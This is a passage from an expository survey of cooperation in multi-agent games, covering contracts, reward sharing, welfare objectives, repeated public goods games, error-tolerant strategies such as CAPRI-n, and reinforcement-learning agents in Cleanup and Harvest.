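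*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) applies similar contracts to learning agents. One agent proposes a rule for transferring rewards according to what the agents do, and any other agent can veto it. If the range of possible contracts is rich enough, the agents reach the highest total in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where each agent's plan is still a best reply at every later point in the game. The proposer wants the total to be as large as possible because it can keep everything beyond what the others would get without a contract.

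The resulting division can be very unequal. Player 2 could propose that player 3 pay player 1 the whole 0.5. Players 1 and 3 would end up with 0, no worse than if they refused, and player 2 would get the entire gain of 0.5. The guarantee can also fail if several agents make proposals.

In experiments, agents that could sign contracts learned to act for the group in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.2. The experiments also included Emergency Merge, a traffic game where the highest total doesn't benefit everyone unless some agents compensate others. More recently, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of contract in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their search method treats a contract's feasibility as a separate objective, and they report that it improved coordination and total rewards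 in social dilemmas.

### When players make their own offers

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain at no cost should reach an efficient outcome. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) tested this reasoning in a model where all players announce binding offers at once and then play the game. They found that players may use these offers to change the game in their own favour, leaving the group worse off.

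In the main example, a player gives up 5 to contribute, and each player gets 4 from the first contribution and 3 from the second. If both contribute, each nets 2. If only one does, that player nets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, contributing is at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other does, which seems to solve the problem.

But player 1 can do better by instead offering player 2 slightly more than 1 for every contribution that *either* of them makes. Player 1's own contribution now costs them more, so only player 2 contributes. Player 1 gets almost 3, player 2 gets slightly more than 0, and the total falls from 4 to 3. Either player could get almost 3 if they alone made offers. No outcome gives both players that much, so offers that lead both to contribute can't be an equilibrium.

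Offers of payment can reduce the total even when the joint maximum is already an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues use a version of Chicken in which the total is highest, at 3, when player 1 swerves and gets 1 while player 2 drives straight and gets 2. Suppose player 1 promises to pay player 2 20 if that outcome occurs. Driving straight is then dominant for player 1, because swerving could mean having to pay, and player 2's best response is to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 without having to pay anything, and player 2 gets 0.

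Offers work better when only one side's behaviour affects the other. Jackson and Wilkie show that two players can reach the efficient outcome in Coase's example of a steel mill whose output harms a laundry.

A third player also helps in their model. With two players, if one promises to pay a large sum for taking some action, the other can cancel the promise by offering to pay the same sum back. With three, a player can promise that sum to *each* of the others, so anyone who wanted to cancel the commitment would have to pay back twice what they would receive. As a result, the players' offers can produce any outcome without randomisation that is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium. In the game with unequal players, this includes universal contribution. However, every Nash equilibrium of the original game can still arise too, including the one in which nobody contributes.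 Jackson and Wilkie add that the advantage of having a third player would largely disappear if coalitions could coordinate their offers.

Other papers find that extra players make agreement harder. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that in a truly voluntary agreement, people first decide whether to take part and then bargain. In their public goods model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small bargaining costs can undo the efficient equilibrium. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that negotiations between two players are efficient in all the equilibria they consider, but that with more than two players who can stay away, some situations have only inefficient equilibria.

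The reason is that an outsider can benefit without giving anything in return, which also made a coalition of three unstable in the equal game at *r* = 2. For example, if player 1's token returned 0.6 to each player instead of 0.5, players 1 and 2 would gain a total of 0.2 from an agreement without player 3, who would get 0.6 for nothing. Player 2 has the same reason to stay out, and if players 2 and 3 both do, player 1 contributes nothing.

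The two results are compatible because players in Jackson and Wilkie's model can't avoid receiving offers, whereas players in Ellingsen and Paltseva's can refuse to negotiate. Whether a third player helps therefore depends on the rules for making agreements.

Geffner and colleagues propose making promises in small steps. In each round, every player may add promises up to a fixed limit, and the players continue only if all of them agree. In their two-player game, player 1 promises in each of six rounds to give player 2 one more point if both choose B. Player 1 ends up with 4 points and player 2 with 3. If either departs from the plan, both stop and choose A, which gives them 0. No single round of promises is large enough to remove that threat.

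Without the steps, player 1 would promise as little as possible. A promise of 1 is enough to make choosing B together an equilibrium, but it leaves player 2 with −2, less than the 0 they had before. *Preplay Losing Contracts* describes a milder case. Player 1 gets 3 at the original equilibrium and would get 7 if both cooperated. A contract makes cooperation an equilibrium but leaves player 1 with less than 6. Player 1 still gains by signing, but wouldn't if the original equilibrium had given them 6.

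Geffner and colleagues prove that small steps can work for any number of players if they start from a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, which is roughly one that small changes to the rewards don't destroy. The players can then reach any division of the highest total that gives everyone more than that equilibrium does. In the game with unequal players, nobody contributing is such an equilibrium, because each player strictly prefers to keep their token. The players can therefore reach 1/6 each, but also 0.01, 0.01 and 0.48. Geffner and colleagues suggest that a default, such as equal division, could settle which division the players choose.

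### Sharing rewards before the game

Instead of putting a price on particular actions, players can agree in advance to share whatever they get. In what Willis and colleagues call reward exchange, each of *n* players keeps a share *s* of their own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If the original rewards are *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, player *i* ends up with

*su*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

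In the linear public goods game with equal players, contributing a token changes the contributor's own reward by *r*/*n* − 1 and raises each other player's by *r*/*n*. After the exchange, the contributor's reward changes by

*s*(*r*/*n* − 1) + (1 − *s*)*r*/*n* = *r*/*n* − *s*.

So a player gains by contributing if *s* is below *r*/*n*, the return per token, and neither gains nor loses if they are equal. With three players, each can keep up to 2/3 of their reward when *r* = 2, but only 2/5 when *r* = 1.2. When everyone contributes, all the rewards are equal and the transfers cancel out, so the agreement changes what the players choose but not what each receives when all contribute.

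The formula resembles Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial weights, but players who exchange rewards actually receive part of each other's reward, while a prosocial agent only acts as if it received part of its partner's.

Reward exchange also works for the unequal players. By the same calculation, contributing changes player 1's reward by 0.5 − *s* and player 2's or 3's by 0.3 − *s*. If *s* is between 0.3 and 0.5, player 1 contributes and the others don't, which is the joint maximum. Player 1 then gets 0.5 − *s* and each of the others gets 0.5*s*. At *s* = 0.4, they get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, all better than the Nash reward. At *s* = 1/3, they all get 1/6, as they did with the side payments. The players don't have to specify who should contribute, but players 2 and 3 must agree to take on part of player 1's loss.

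Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share that players can keep under equal exchange while cooperation remains dominant. Their *general* self-interest level allows each player to give different shares to different players. It is the largest share that the player who keeps the least can retain. A high level means that a little sharing is enough to resolve the dilemma. For games too complex to write out as a table, researchers can estimate the level with trained agents.

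The two levels can differ when players affect only some of the others. In the cyclical prisoner's dilemma, a player who helps loses 1 and gives 3 to the next player. Equal exchange lets everyone keep 3/5, but each player needs to reward only the one person who can help them. If everyone gives that person 1/4 and keeps 3/4, a player who helps loses 3/4 of a point and gets back 1/4 of 3, which is the same amount. The general level is also 3/5 in the symmetrical version, but targeting doesn't help there because everyone affects everyone else. It doesn't help in the equal public goods game either, since each token benefits all players alike.

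Adding players leaves the general level at 3/4 in the cyclical version but lowers it in the symmetrical version, to 1/4 with ten players. Willis and colleagues conclude that players who are strongly connected only to a few neighbours can keep more of their rewards as the group grows.

These calculations assume that the total is highest when everyone cooperates. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game, Too Many Cooks in Prison, to show what happens when it isn't. They compare it to paying taxes in a country where the government spends the first revenue well and wastes the rest.

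| Cooperators | Each cooperator | Each defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | – | 6 |

The total is highest when exactly two players cooperate, but equal exchange doesn't determine which two. If everyone keeps 3/5, each of the three joint maxima becomes a Nash equilibrium, but the players need a shared signal to choose one. Without a signal, they can name a defector in advance and use unequal transfers to make that joint maximum dominant. If player 1 is to defect, player 1 gives 4/11 to each of the other two, and each of them gives 8/11 to the other. Everyone then keeps only 3/11, the game's general self-interest level.

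The level is so low because players 2 and 3 must prefer to cooperate whatever happens, even if player 1 unexpectedly cooperates too, which lowers the total. The named defector also ends up with only about 1.09, while each cooperator gets 2.95, so the players may argue about who has to defect. Willis and colleagues leave the fairness of the final division for later work. They suggest comparing it with each player's Shapley value, the average amount a player adds to the coalitions they join.

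Players may also refuse to sign an agreement to share rewards. In Willis and colleagues' version of Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each, but a lone defector gets 4. A player who expects the other to cooperate anyway has no reason to sign, since the agreement would lower their reward from 4 to 3.

### Choosing a different target

If players can't transfer rewards, they might aim for something other than the highest total. The main alternatives are maximizing the reward of the worst-off player, which Willis and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, and maximizing the Nash bargaining objective. This objective is the product of the players' gains over a "disagreement point", the rewards they would get if they failed to agree. Here that point is the Nash equilibrium, where everyone gets 0.

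With *q* as before, the product of the three gains is (0.6*q* − 0.5)(0.5 − 0.4*q*)². It is highest where 0.6/(0.6*q* − 0.5) = 0.8/(0.5 − 0.4*q*), which gives *q* = 35/36, or about 0.97.

| Target | Player 1 | Players 2 and 3 | Player 1's reward | Reward of each other player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Contributes | Keep their tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | Contributes | Contribute with probability 5/6 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
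| Product of gains | Contributes | Contribute with probability 0.97 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.306 |
| Worst-off player's reward | Contributes | Contribute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

One argument for maximizing the total is that people might choose to do so before knowing their roles. A player with an equal chance of being player 1, 2 or 3 expects 1/6 from the joint maximum and only 0.1 from universal contribution. But whoever turns out to be player 1 then has good reason to object. Adding up rewards also requires a common unit. Multiplying all of player 1's rewards by 3 changes none of player 1's preferences, but it reverses the joint maximum, so that players 2 and 3 contribute while player 1 keeps the token, for rewards of 1.8, −0.4 and −0.4.

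Maximising the worst-off player's reward protects player 1, because it never leaves anyone below 0 here. Critics object that it would impose any loss on better-off players, however large, to give the worst-off player a tiny gain. It also requires comparing how well off the players are, so their starting positions matter. If player 1 began with 1 extra point, everyone would end with 0.5 when only player 1 contributed, and this rule would choose the same policy as maximising the total.

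*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) describes a desirable property for such objectives. A joint policy should score higher than another if it leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. The total always has this property, but the worst-off player's reward doesn't, because raising anyone else's reward may leave the score unchanged.

The product of gains can be used even if the players' rewards have no common unit. Multiplying player 1's rewards by 3 triples every product, so the best policy stays the same. Adding a point to all of player 1's rewards also raises the disagreement point by one, so player 1's gain doesn't change. As long as everyone gains something, the product has the property that Mukobi and colleagues want. If one player gains nothing, the product is 0 however much the others get, so the policy with a total of 1/3 scores no better than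 nobody contributing.

The Nash policy's main weakness is that it depends on each player's disagreement point, the reward they get if there is no agreement. If player 1 could get 0.04 by walking away, the product would be highest with universal contribution, which raises player 1's reward from 0.083 to 0.1. Players therefore have a reason to improve their own disagreement point or worsen others' before they bargain. An unfair starting point can also carry over into the outcome. In their tests of language models on a seven-player board game, Mukobi and colleagues set every disagreement point to 0.

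Whichever target the players choose, each still gains by keeping their token, so the group needs some way to enforce the policy. Side payments and reward exchange change these incentives and remove most of the disagreement between the targets. If the players can divide the total as they like, all three targets lead to the same policy, in which only player 1 contributes. A division of 1/6 each then maximises both the worst-off player's reward and the product of gains, while the total is the same under any division.

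## The public goods game played repeatedly

Side payments and reward exchange make contributing worthwhile by changing the rewards. Repetition can do the same without changing them, because players can base each contribution on what the others did in the previous round.

### Contribute until someone stops

Suppose *n* players play the linear public goods game round after round, with a discount factor of γ, which can also stand for the chance that there is a next round. Everyone contributes in every round until someone keeps a token, after which nobody contributes again. Game theorists call this policy grim trigger.

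A player who always contributes gets *r* − 1 per round, worth (*r* − 1)/(1 − γ) in all. A player who keeps a token while the others contribute gets *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* once and 0 from then on. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

(*r* − 1)/(1 − γ) ≥ *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*,

which rearranges to

γ ≥ (*n* − *r*)/(*r*(*n* − 1)).

With three players, the joint maximum is a Nash outcome exactly when γ is at least 1/4 for *r* = 2, or at least 3/4 for *r* = 1.2. The threat to stop contributing is also credible, because nobody gains by contributing alone once the others have stopped.

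These equal the break-even figures in the one-shot game. A player who contributes this round loses 1 − *r*/*n* and gets the others to contribute their tokens next round, which is worth γ*r*(*n* − 1)/*n* to that player today.

As in the experiments on group size, whether a third player makes cooperation harder depends on whether the multiplier or each player's return per token stays fixed. With a multiplier of 1.2, γ must be at least 2/3 for two players, 3/4 for three and almost 5/6 for a very large group. If each token instead always returns 2/3 of a token to every player, the minimum γ falls from 1/2 for two players to 1/4 for three.

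A harsher punishment would not lower these thresholds, because a player who keeps their token always gets at least 0, the Nash reward. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) shows that if the others can't push a defector's reward below the Nash reward, no arrangement based on what everyone can observe sustains permanent full cooperation where grim trigger fails. Imperfect detection raises the thresholds. If the others notice a defection only half the time, γ must be at least 2/5 at *r* = 2 and 6/7 at *r* = 1.2.

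Grim trigger also needs an uncertain or distant end. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody contributes in it. Nobody then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) restores cooperation in games of fixed length by having players build up stakes that deter defection in the final rounds.

Cooperation can weaken even when players are patient enough to sustain it. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested language-model agents in four repeated dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with *r* = 1.5 and γ = 0.99, and reports that longer recall erodes the agents' intention to cooperate. In that game, grim trigger needs a γ of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation.

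### The folk theorem

The same threat can support many outcomes besides full contribution. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average rewards that give everyone more than a certain minimum. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) presents a version in which the minimum is each player's reward at some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and players enforce the outcome with grim trigger. *CoopEval* (2026) uses threats of the same kind to show that reputation and mediation can also sustain outcomes that everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium.

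At *r* = 2, all of these plans are equilibria for players who are patient enough:

| Plan | Average rewards | Total | Lowest γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Only players 2 and 3 contribute | 4/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Everyone contributes every other round | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| Nobody contributes | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Any |

Under the second plan, players 2 and 3 put up with a permanent free rider because otherwise everyone stops contributing. So repetition makes the joint maximum possible but doesn't ensure that the players reach it. *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (Li and Hao, 2019) describes the remaining problem as picking out the good equilibria.

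Repetition also cannot support every joint maximum. In the game with unequal players, the joint maximum gives player 1 −0.5 every round, less than the 0 they can secure, so it is not an equilibrium however patient the players are. Everyone contributing, which gives each player 0.1, can be an equilibrium in that game when γ is at least 7/8.

A stronger version of the theorem lowers the minimum reward to the lowest level that the other players can force on a player. In the linear game, this level is also 0. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove the stronger version for two players without further conditions. For three or more, they add a condition called "full dimensionality", which roughly means that the players' rewards can vary independently.

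To see why this condition might matter, suppose three players each get 1 if all three choose the same one of two actions, and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, but they also get 0, and any later reward for carrying out the punishment would go equally to the player they punished. The linear public goods game satisfies the condition because each player's decision to contribute changes the three rewards in a different way.

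All this assumes that players see what everyone did. *Test-then-Punish* aims to extend the result to players who see one another's behaviour imperfectly and must use statistical tests to detect deviations. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) is part of research on players linked by a network, some of whom observe only their neighbours.

### Punishment that harms bystanders

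With two players, withholding a token to punish a defector hurts only the defector, but with three it reduces the payoff of each other player by *r*/3, whether or not they defected. At *r* = 2, if player 2 withholds a token to punish player 1, players 1 and 3 each lose 2/3.

At *r* = 2, grim trigger makes the two loyal players permanently give up a reward of 1 each per round. They might prefer to keep contributing without the defector, but the defector would then get 4/3 per round, more than under full cooperation. At *r* = 1.2, the loyal players would each get −0.2 per round if they kept contributing.

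At *r* = 2, the loyal players can compromise by both withholding in one round and both contributing in the next. The defector then averages 2/3 and each loyal player averages 1/6. This still deters the defection, but each loyal player must now resist the temptation to cheat the other, which requires a γ of about 0.71 instead of 0.25. *Refundable Deposits* reports a similar tradeoff in groups of eight playing ten rounds. Some players can continue to cooperate after a defection, but preventing the defection then requires larger stakes, because the defector still benefits from the cooperators' tokens.

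Another way to spare bystanders would be for only one player to punish. Suppose player 1 always withholds, player 2 responds by withholding and player 3 continues to contribute. Player 1 then gets *r*/3 per round instead of *r* − 1, which is a loss at *r* = 2 (2/3 instead of 1) but a gain at *r* = 1.2 (0.4 instead of 0.2). Li and Hao prove that, in general, one player can make full cooperation every opponent's best outcome only if *r* exceeds *n*/2. Every two-player public goods dilemma meets this condition. With three players, *r* must exceed 1.5, the same threshold below which a pair gains by withholding together.

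Li and Hao tested this with learning agents in a three-player game at *r* = 2. One player used a fixed policy that meets their condition. When a second player used it too, the third quickly learned to cooperate. When the other two learned independently, cooperation collapsed even though the fixed policy made it the best response, because each was adapting to a partner whose behaviour kept changing. When those two learned as an alliance against a policy announced in advance, all three ended up cooperating.

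Bystanders also suffer when players rely on reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a large population whose members meet in random groups of three and know each other's reputations, good or bad. The most robust rules share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". A good player grouped with one good and one bad player therefore withholds help, and the other good player loses as well.

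This severity is needed when *r* is low. At *r* = 2, the researchers found 656 combinations of social norm and cooperative policy that resist invasion by any other policy. At *r* = 1.1, only 128 did, and all of them followed the principle. But 12 of those 128 have a tipping point that models of pairs lack. If too few players start with good reputations, almost everyone ends up with a bad one and cooperation disappears. Wei and colleagues also asked language models to judge such situations. Given more social information, the models moved towards punishing by defection, but they didn't follow the whole principle.

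### After a single mistake

Players sometimes withhold by accident. Tit-for-tat, the best-known forgiving policy for two players, copies the other player's last move. One way to extend it to three is to contribute only if both of the others did last time. At *r* = 2, a single mistake then leads to this:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Net rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes | 1, 1, 1 |
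| 2 | Withholds by mistake | Contributes | Contributes | 4/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | Contributes | Withholds | Withholds | −1/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 4 | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds | 0, 0, 0 |

By the end of round 3, player 1 has fully made up the others' loss, since each player's rewards from rounds 2 and 3 add up to 1. But players 2 and 3 have seen each other withhold. The rule treats punishment as defection, so each punishes the other, and nobody contributes again. If players also counted their own last move, cooperation would end one round sooner.

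Two players who use tit-for-tat also fail to recover, but less badly. They take turns withholding, so in each round one of them contributes and together they get half the highest possible total.

A softer rule, such as contributing if at least one other player did, avoids the collapse but can be exploited. If player 1 always withheld, players 2 and 3 would keep each other contributing, and player 1 would get 4/3 per round.

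### Strategies that recover and can't be exploited

Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, looked for a policy that avoids both problems. They required three things of it, measuring rewards as long-run averages without discounting:

- Efficiency: if everyone uses the policy, they almost always all contribute, provided mistakes are rare enough.
- Defensibility: no other player ever gets a higher average reward than someone who uses the policy, even if the others conspire.
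- Distinguishability: someone who uses the policy does strictly better than players who always contribute.

Efficiency and defensibility together make the policy a Nash equilibrium. If one player switches to another policy, defensibility means the switcher gets no more than any other player. The total payoff can't exceed *n*(*r* − 1), so the switcher gets at most *r* − 1, which is what each player got before the switch. This holds for any *r* between 1 and *n*.

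The researchers first checked every deterministic policy for three players that looks back two rounds, about 1.1 trillion in all. Of these, 3,483,008 were defensible, but none of those was efficient. The best of the defensible policies reached full cooperation only about an eighth of the time.

The obstacle is how groups move between full cooperation and full defection. A player who sees one other player contribute by accident while the third withholds can't safely contribute in response, because the third may always withhold. So escaping full defection takes at least two mistakes. If two mistakes can also destroy full cooperation, the group keeps moving back and forth between cooperation and defection. Full cooperation therefore has to survive any two mistakes, which requires a policy to look back three rounds.

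Murase and Baek prove that, in general, the policy's memory must cover at least *n* rounds. If it is shorter, the other players can conspire against someone using the policy by defecting first, then imitating the moves of loyal players who are forgiving someone else's mistakes. The victim no longer sees who defected first, returns to cooperation, and can be exploited again.

The three-player problem has a solution when players remember three rounds. Murase and Baek constructed 256 "successful strategies" by adding exceptions to the best two-round policies. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) shows that one of these two-round policies, which covers 64 possible histories, can be reduced to a machine with six internal states.

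Murase and Baek summarise the behaviour in seven rules:

1. Preserve cooperation if everyone contributed last time.
2. Test whether the others are naive, by withholding again if they didn't respond to an earlier defection.
3. Retreat and contribute if they did respond.
4. Forgive a defector after one punishment.
5. Contribute again if you and another player happen to contribute together after a general breakdown.
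6. Stop withholding if you have been the only defector for two rounds.
7. Look one round further back when the last two don't settle what to do.

In the example above, these rules produce the same moves as tit-for-tat in rounds 2 and 3. In round 4, however, player 1 accepts the punishment and contributes. Players 2 and 3 recognise that they were both punishing player 1 and contribute too.

The search could not go much further, since three players with a three-round memory already have about 10^86 possible policies. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, therefore designed a policy for any number of players by reasoning instead of enumeration. A "friendly rival" is a policy that is both efficient and defensible. Theirs is called CAPRI-*n*, after the initials of its five rules:

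| Rule | Situation | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Everyone contributed last round | Contribute |
| Accept | Since the last full cooperation, no one has withheld more often than you | Contribute |
| Punish | Since the last full cooperation, someone has withheld more often than you | Withhold |
| Recover | Nobody remembers full cooperation, but all except one player contributed last round | Contribute |
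| In all other cases | | Withhold |

The first three rules apply only while the numbers of tokens the players have withheld in the rounds they remember differ by less than *n*. Counting withheld tokens works because the game is linear, so players who have withheld equally often over some period have earned equal rewards in it, whatever the order of events.

After player 1's mistake in the example, player 1 has withheld once and the others haven't, so player 1 contributes while the other two withhold as punishment. All three have then withheld once, so they all contribute.

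Further mistakes take longer to repair. If player 1 accidentally withholds again just as cooperation is about to return, the others have to punish once more, and full cooperation resumes in the fifth round, counting the first mistake as round one. Players must still remember the last full cooperation at that point, so CAPRI-*n* uses a memory of 2*n* − 1 rounds. For three players this is five rounds, while the successful strategies that the search had found use three.

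With one mistake in every 10,000 moves, groups using the policy cooperated fully 99.9% of the time with two players, 99.7% with three and 97.8% with four. For four players the evidence comes from simulation, because an exact check needed too much computation. When the researchers simulated populations in which players copy more successful policies, the three-player version dominated the 64 policies with a one-round memory in most of the conditions tested. None of 5 million random policies with a five-round memory was more likely to displace it than expected by chance. Murase and Baek have proved this resistance only for two players.

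These results depend on averaging over a very long run. At that error rate, three players who fall into full defection have about a 3 in 100 million chance of escaping each round, so they would wait about 33 million rounds on average. Players who discount the future would care far more about where they start than about the long-run average.

Win-stay, lose-shift is a much simpler policy that recovers just as fast from a single mistake. A player contributes if either everyone or no one did last round, so after player 1's mistake, all three withhold once and then all contribute. But a permanent defector can exploit this policy, because the other two contribute every other round. At *r* = 2, the defector averages 2/3 and the others average 1/6, though the defector would still have done better by cooperating. At *r* = 1.2, the defector averages 0.4, twice the reward from full cooperation. Li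 and Hao's condition for this policy to enforce cooperation among three players is again that *r* exceeds 1.5.

### Responses aimed at one player

Withholding a token in the public goods game hurts bystanders too, because a player can't withhold it from one person only. In other dilemmas, players can choose whom to help. Ord and Blair extended the repeated prisoner's dilemma to many players who know the past interactions between every pair. If player 1 defects in a game of pairwise exchanges, players 2 and 3 can stop helping player 1 and keep helping each other.

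Circular dilemmas are harder because nobody can return a favour directly. In the cyclical prisoner's dilemma, a player who helps loses 1 and the next player gains 3. Ordinary tit-for-tat would have player 1 repay player 2, but player 1 receives help from player 3. Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues, in *Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, represent such relationships as a graph whose arrows can show who is able to help whom. Graph-based tit-for-tat uses this graph, so help can count as returned when it comes back through a third player.

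Seeing what happens around the whole circle helps players restore cooperation after one of them fails to help. Suppose each player sees only whether they received help, and passes help on only if they did. If player 1 fails to help player 2 once, player 2 then fails to help player 3, who is innocent, and then player 3 fails to help player 1. One player fails to help in each round, so the total stays at 4 per round instead of 6. If player 3 can see what player 1 did, player 3 can withhold help from player 1 for one round while player 2 continues as normal. Player 1 then loses 3 for having saved 1, the punishment harms nobody else, and all three can cooperate again in the next round.

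Knowing who defected doesn't help players target their punishment when the good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop a particular person from benefiting. It does help them decide when to stop punishing, as the counts in CAPRI-*n* do. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) draws the same contrast between its two tests of language-model agents. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent can reciprocate with a specific partner, while in a four-player game of cleaning and harvesting, the whole group must sustain a resource that a free rider can also use. Players who share a non-excludable good can still respond to one person if they deal with each other in other ways, for example by refusing to lend tools to a neighbour who didn't help with the well.

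## Agents trained on group reward

The repeated public goods game is small enough to analyse by hand or search by computer. In many other games, players move around a map, see only part of it and act hundreds of times, so there are too many possible policies to list. For these games, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually shifts its policy towards those that earned more reward. They train each agent on its own reward to approximate a Nash policy, or on the sum or average of all agents' rewards to approximate a prosocial policy. The sum and the average rank joint policies in the same way.

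Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents in a two-player game called Coins, some on their own reward and others on the sum of both players' rewards. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear on a 5 × 5 board. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, so the total falls by 1. Agents trained on their own reward ended up taking every coin, while those trained on the sum took only coins of their own colour.

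### How each method can miss its target

An agent trained on its own reward treats the other agents as part of its environment. If training converges and each agent's policy is a best reply to the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. But training may never converge, because each agent is adapting to others that are also changing. It may also converge to a policy that small changes can't improve, although a very different policy would earn more.

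A game may also have several equilibria, and a training run finds at most one of them. In Coins, an agent that sees only the current board can't reward its partner for past cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that agents with memory can, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium and training may still end there.

Training on the sum of rewards gives all the agents the same objective, which removes the conflict of interest, but they still need to coordinate. In the game where it takes two of three neighbours to move a fallen tree, the total is 0 if nobody helps, −1 if one person does and 4 if two do. An agent that tries helping alone lowers the total, so agents that explore separately can get stuck at 0 instead of reaching 4.

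### Switching between two learned policies

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), the two-player agent described earlier, uses both kinds of training. When its partner has gained too much by deviating, it temporarily switches from the cooperative policy to the selfish one. It estimates the gain by simulating the game many times from the partner's actual move and many times from the move the cooperative policy prescribed. It runs more simulations to decide how long to punish.

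Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this agent with three simpler policies in Coins:

| Policy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting too | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. Grim trigger did no better than constant defection, because it treated any move its own policy would not have chosen as a defection, and two learned policies rarely choose the same move every time. A selfish agent trained from scratch learned to cooperate with amTFT but to exploit an unconditional cooperator.

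In a larger group, switching to the selfish policy would hurt bystanders as well as the defector. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness over Equality* that researchers have instead mainly tried giving agents an internal motive to act for the group.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games have become standard tests of this approach. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used both in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, with groups of five agents. Each agent sees only the area around it and gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

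In Cleanup, apples grow only if the water supply is clean enough. Waste builds up steadily, and an agent earns nothing while it is away from the orchard clearing the waste. Cleanup is a public goods game because every agent benefits from clean water, no matter who cleaned it.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. As with the villagers' forest, each agent gains by taking more now, while the group bears the later loss. In both games, an agent can fine another by hitting it with a beam. Later researchers changed the number of agents, the length of the game and the effect of the beam, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

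Agents trained on their own reward did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues say that training on the group's reward doesn't work well either, because of the "lazy agent" problem. Under a shared reward, an agent gets the same amount for an apple whoever picked it. If its teammates are doing well, an agent that stands still earns a good reward and may learn to keep standing still. The effect of its own work is also hard to detect because the reward varies with what everyone else does. Unlike a free rider, a lazy agent gains nothing by leaving the work to others, but it has failed to learn that working would raise its own reward.

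Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents a dislike of inequality, using a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agent *i* with reward *r*ᵢ acts as if its reward were

*r*ᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which *i* is ahead).

The α term penalizes having less than others, like envy, and the β term penalizes having more, like guilt. In the three-player public goods game with *r* = 2, a player who withholds while the other two contribute gets 4/3 instead of 1 and ends up 1 ahead of each of them. Guilt reduces the value of withholding to 4/3 − β, so full contribution becomes an equilibrium once β reaches 1/3. At *r* = 1.2, β must reach 0.6. Nobody contributing is still an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would lose reward and fall behind the others. Envy doesn't deter a free rider directly, but it gives the other players a reason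 to impose fines.

Agents in Cleanup and Harvest earn rewards at different moments, so they compare running totals in which older rewards fade. Guilt worked particularly well in Cleanup, provided enough agents had it. Envy worked better in Harvest, where one envious agent out of five was enough for a large improvement. Hughes and colleagues think timing explains part of the effect. The damage from overharvesting comes much later, when an agent can hardly connect it to its actions, whereas guilt and fines follow at once.

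McKee and colleagues (2020) then studied groups whose members had different social preferences. As Demir and colleagues describe the method, each agent has a target ratio of the others' average reward to its own, and it loses reward as the actual ratio moves away from that target.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put altruism and fairness into one formula. An agent that expects a long-run reward of *x* for itself and *y* for its partner maximises

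(α*x*^ρ + (1 − α)*y*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

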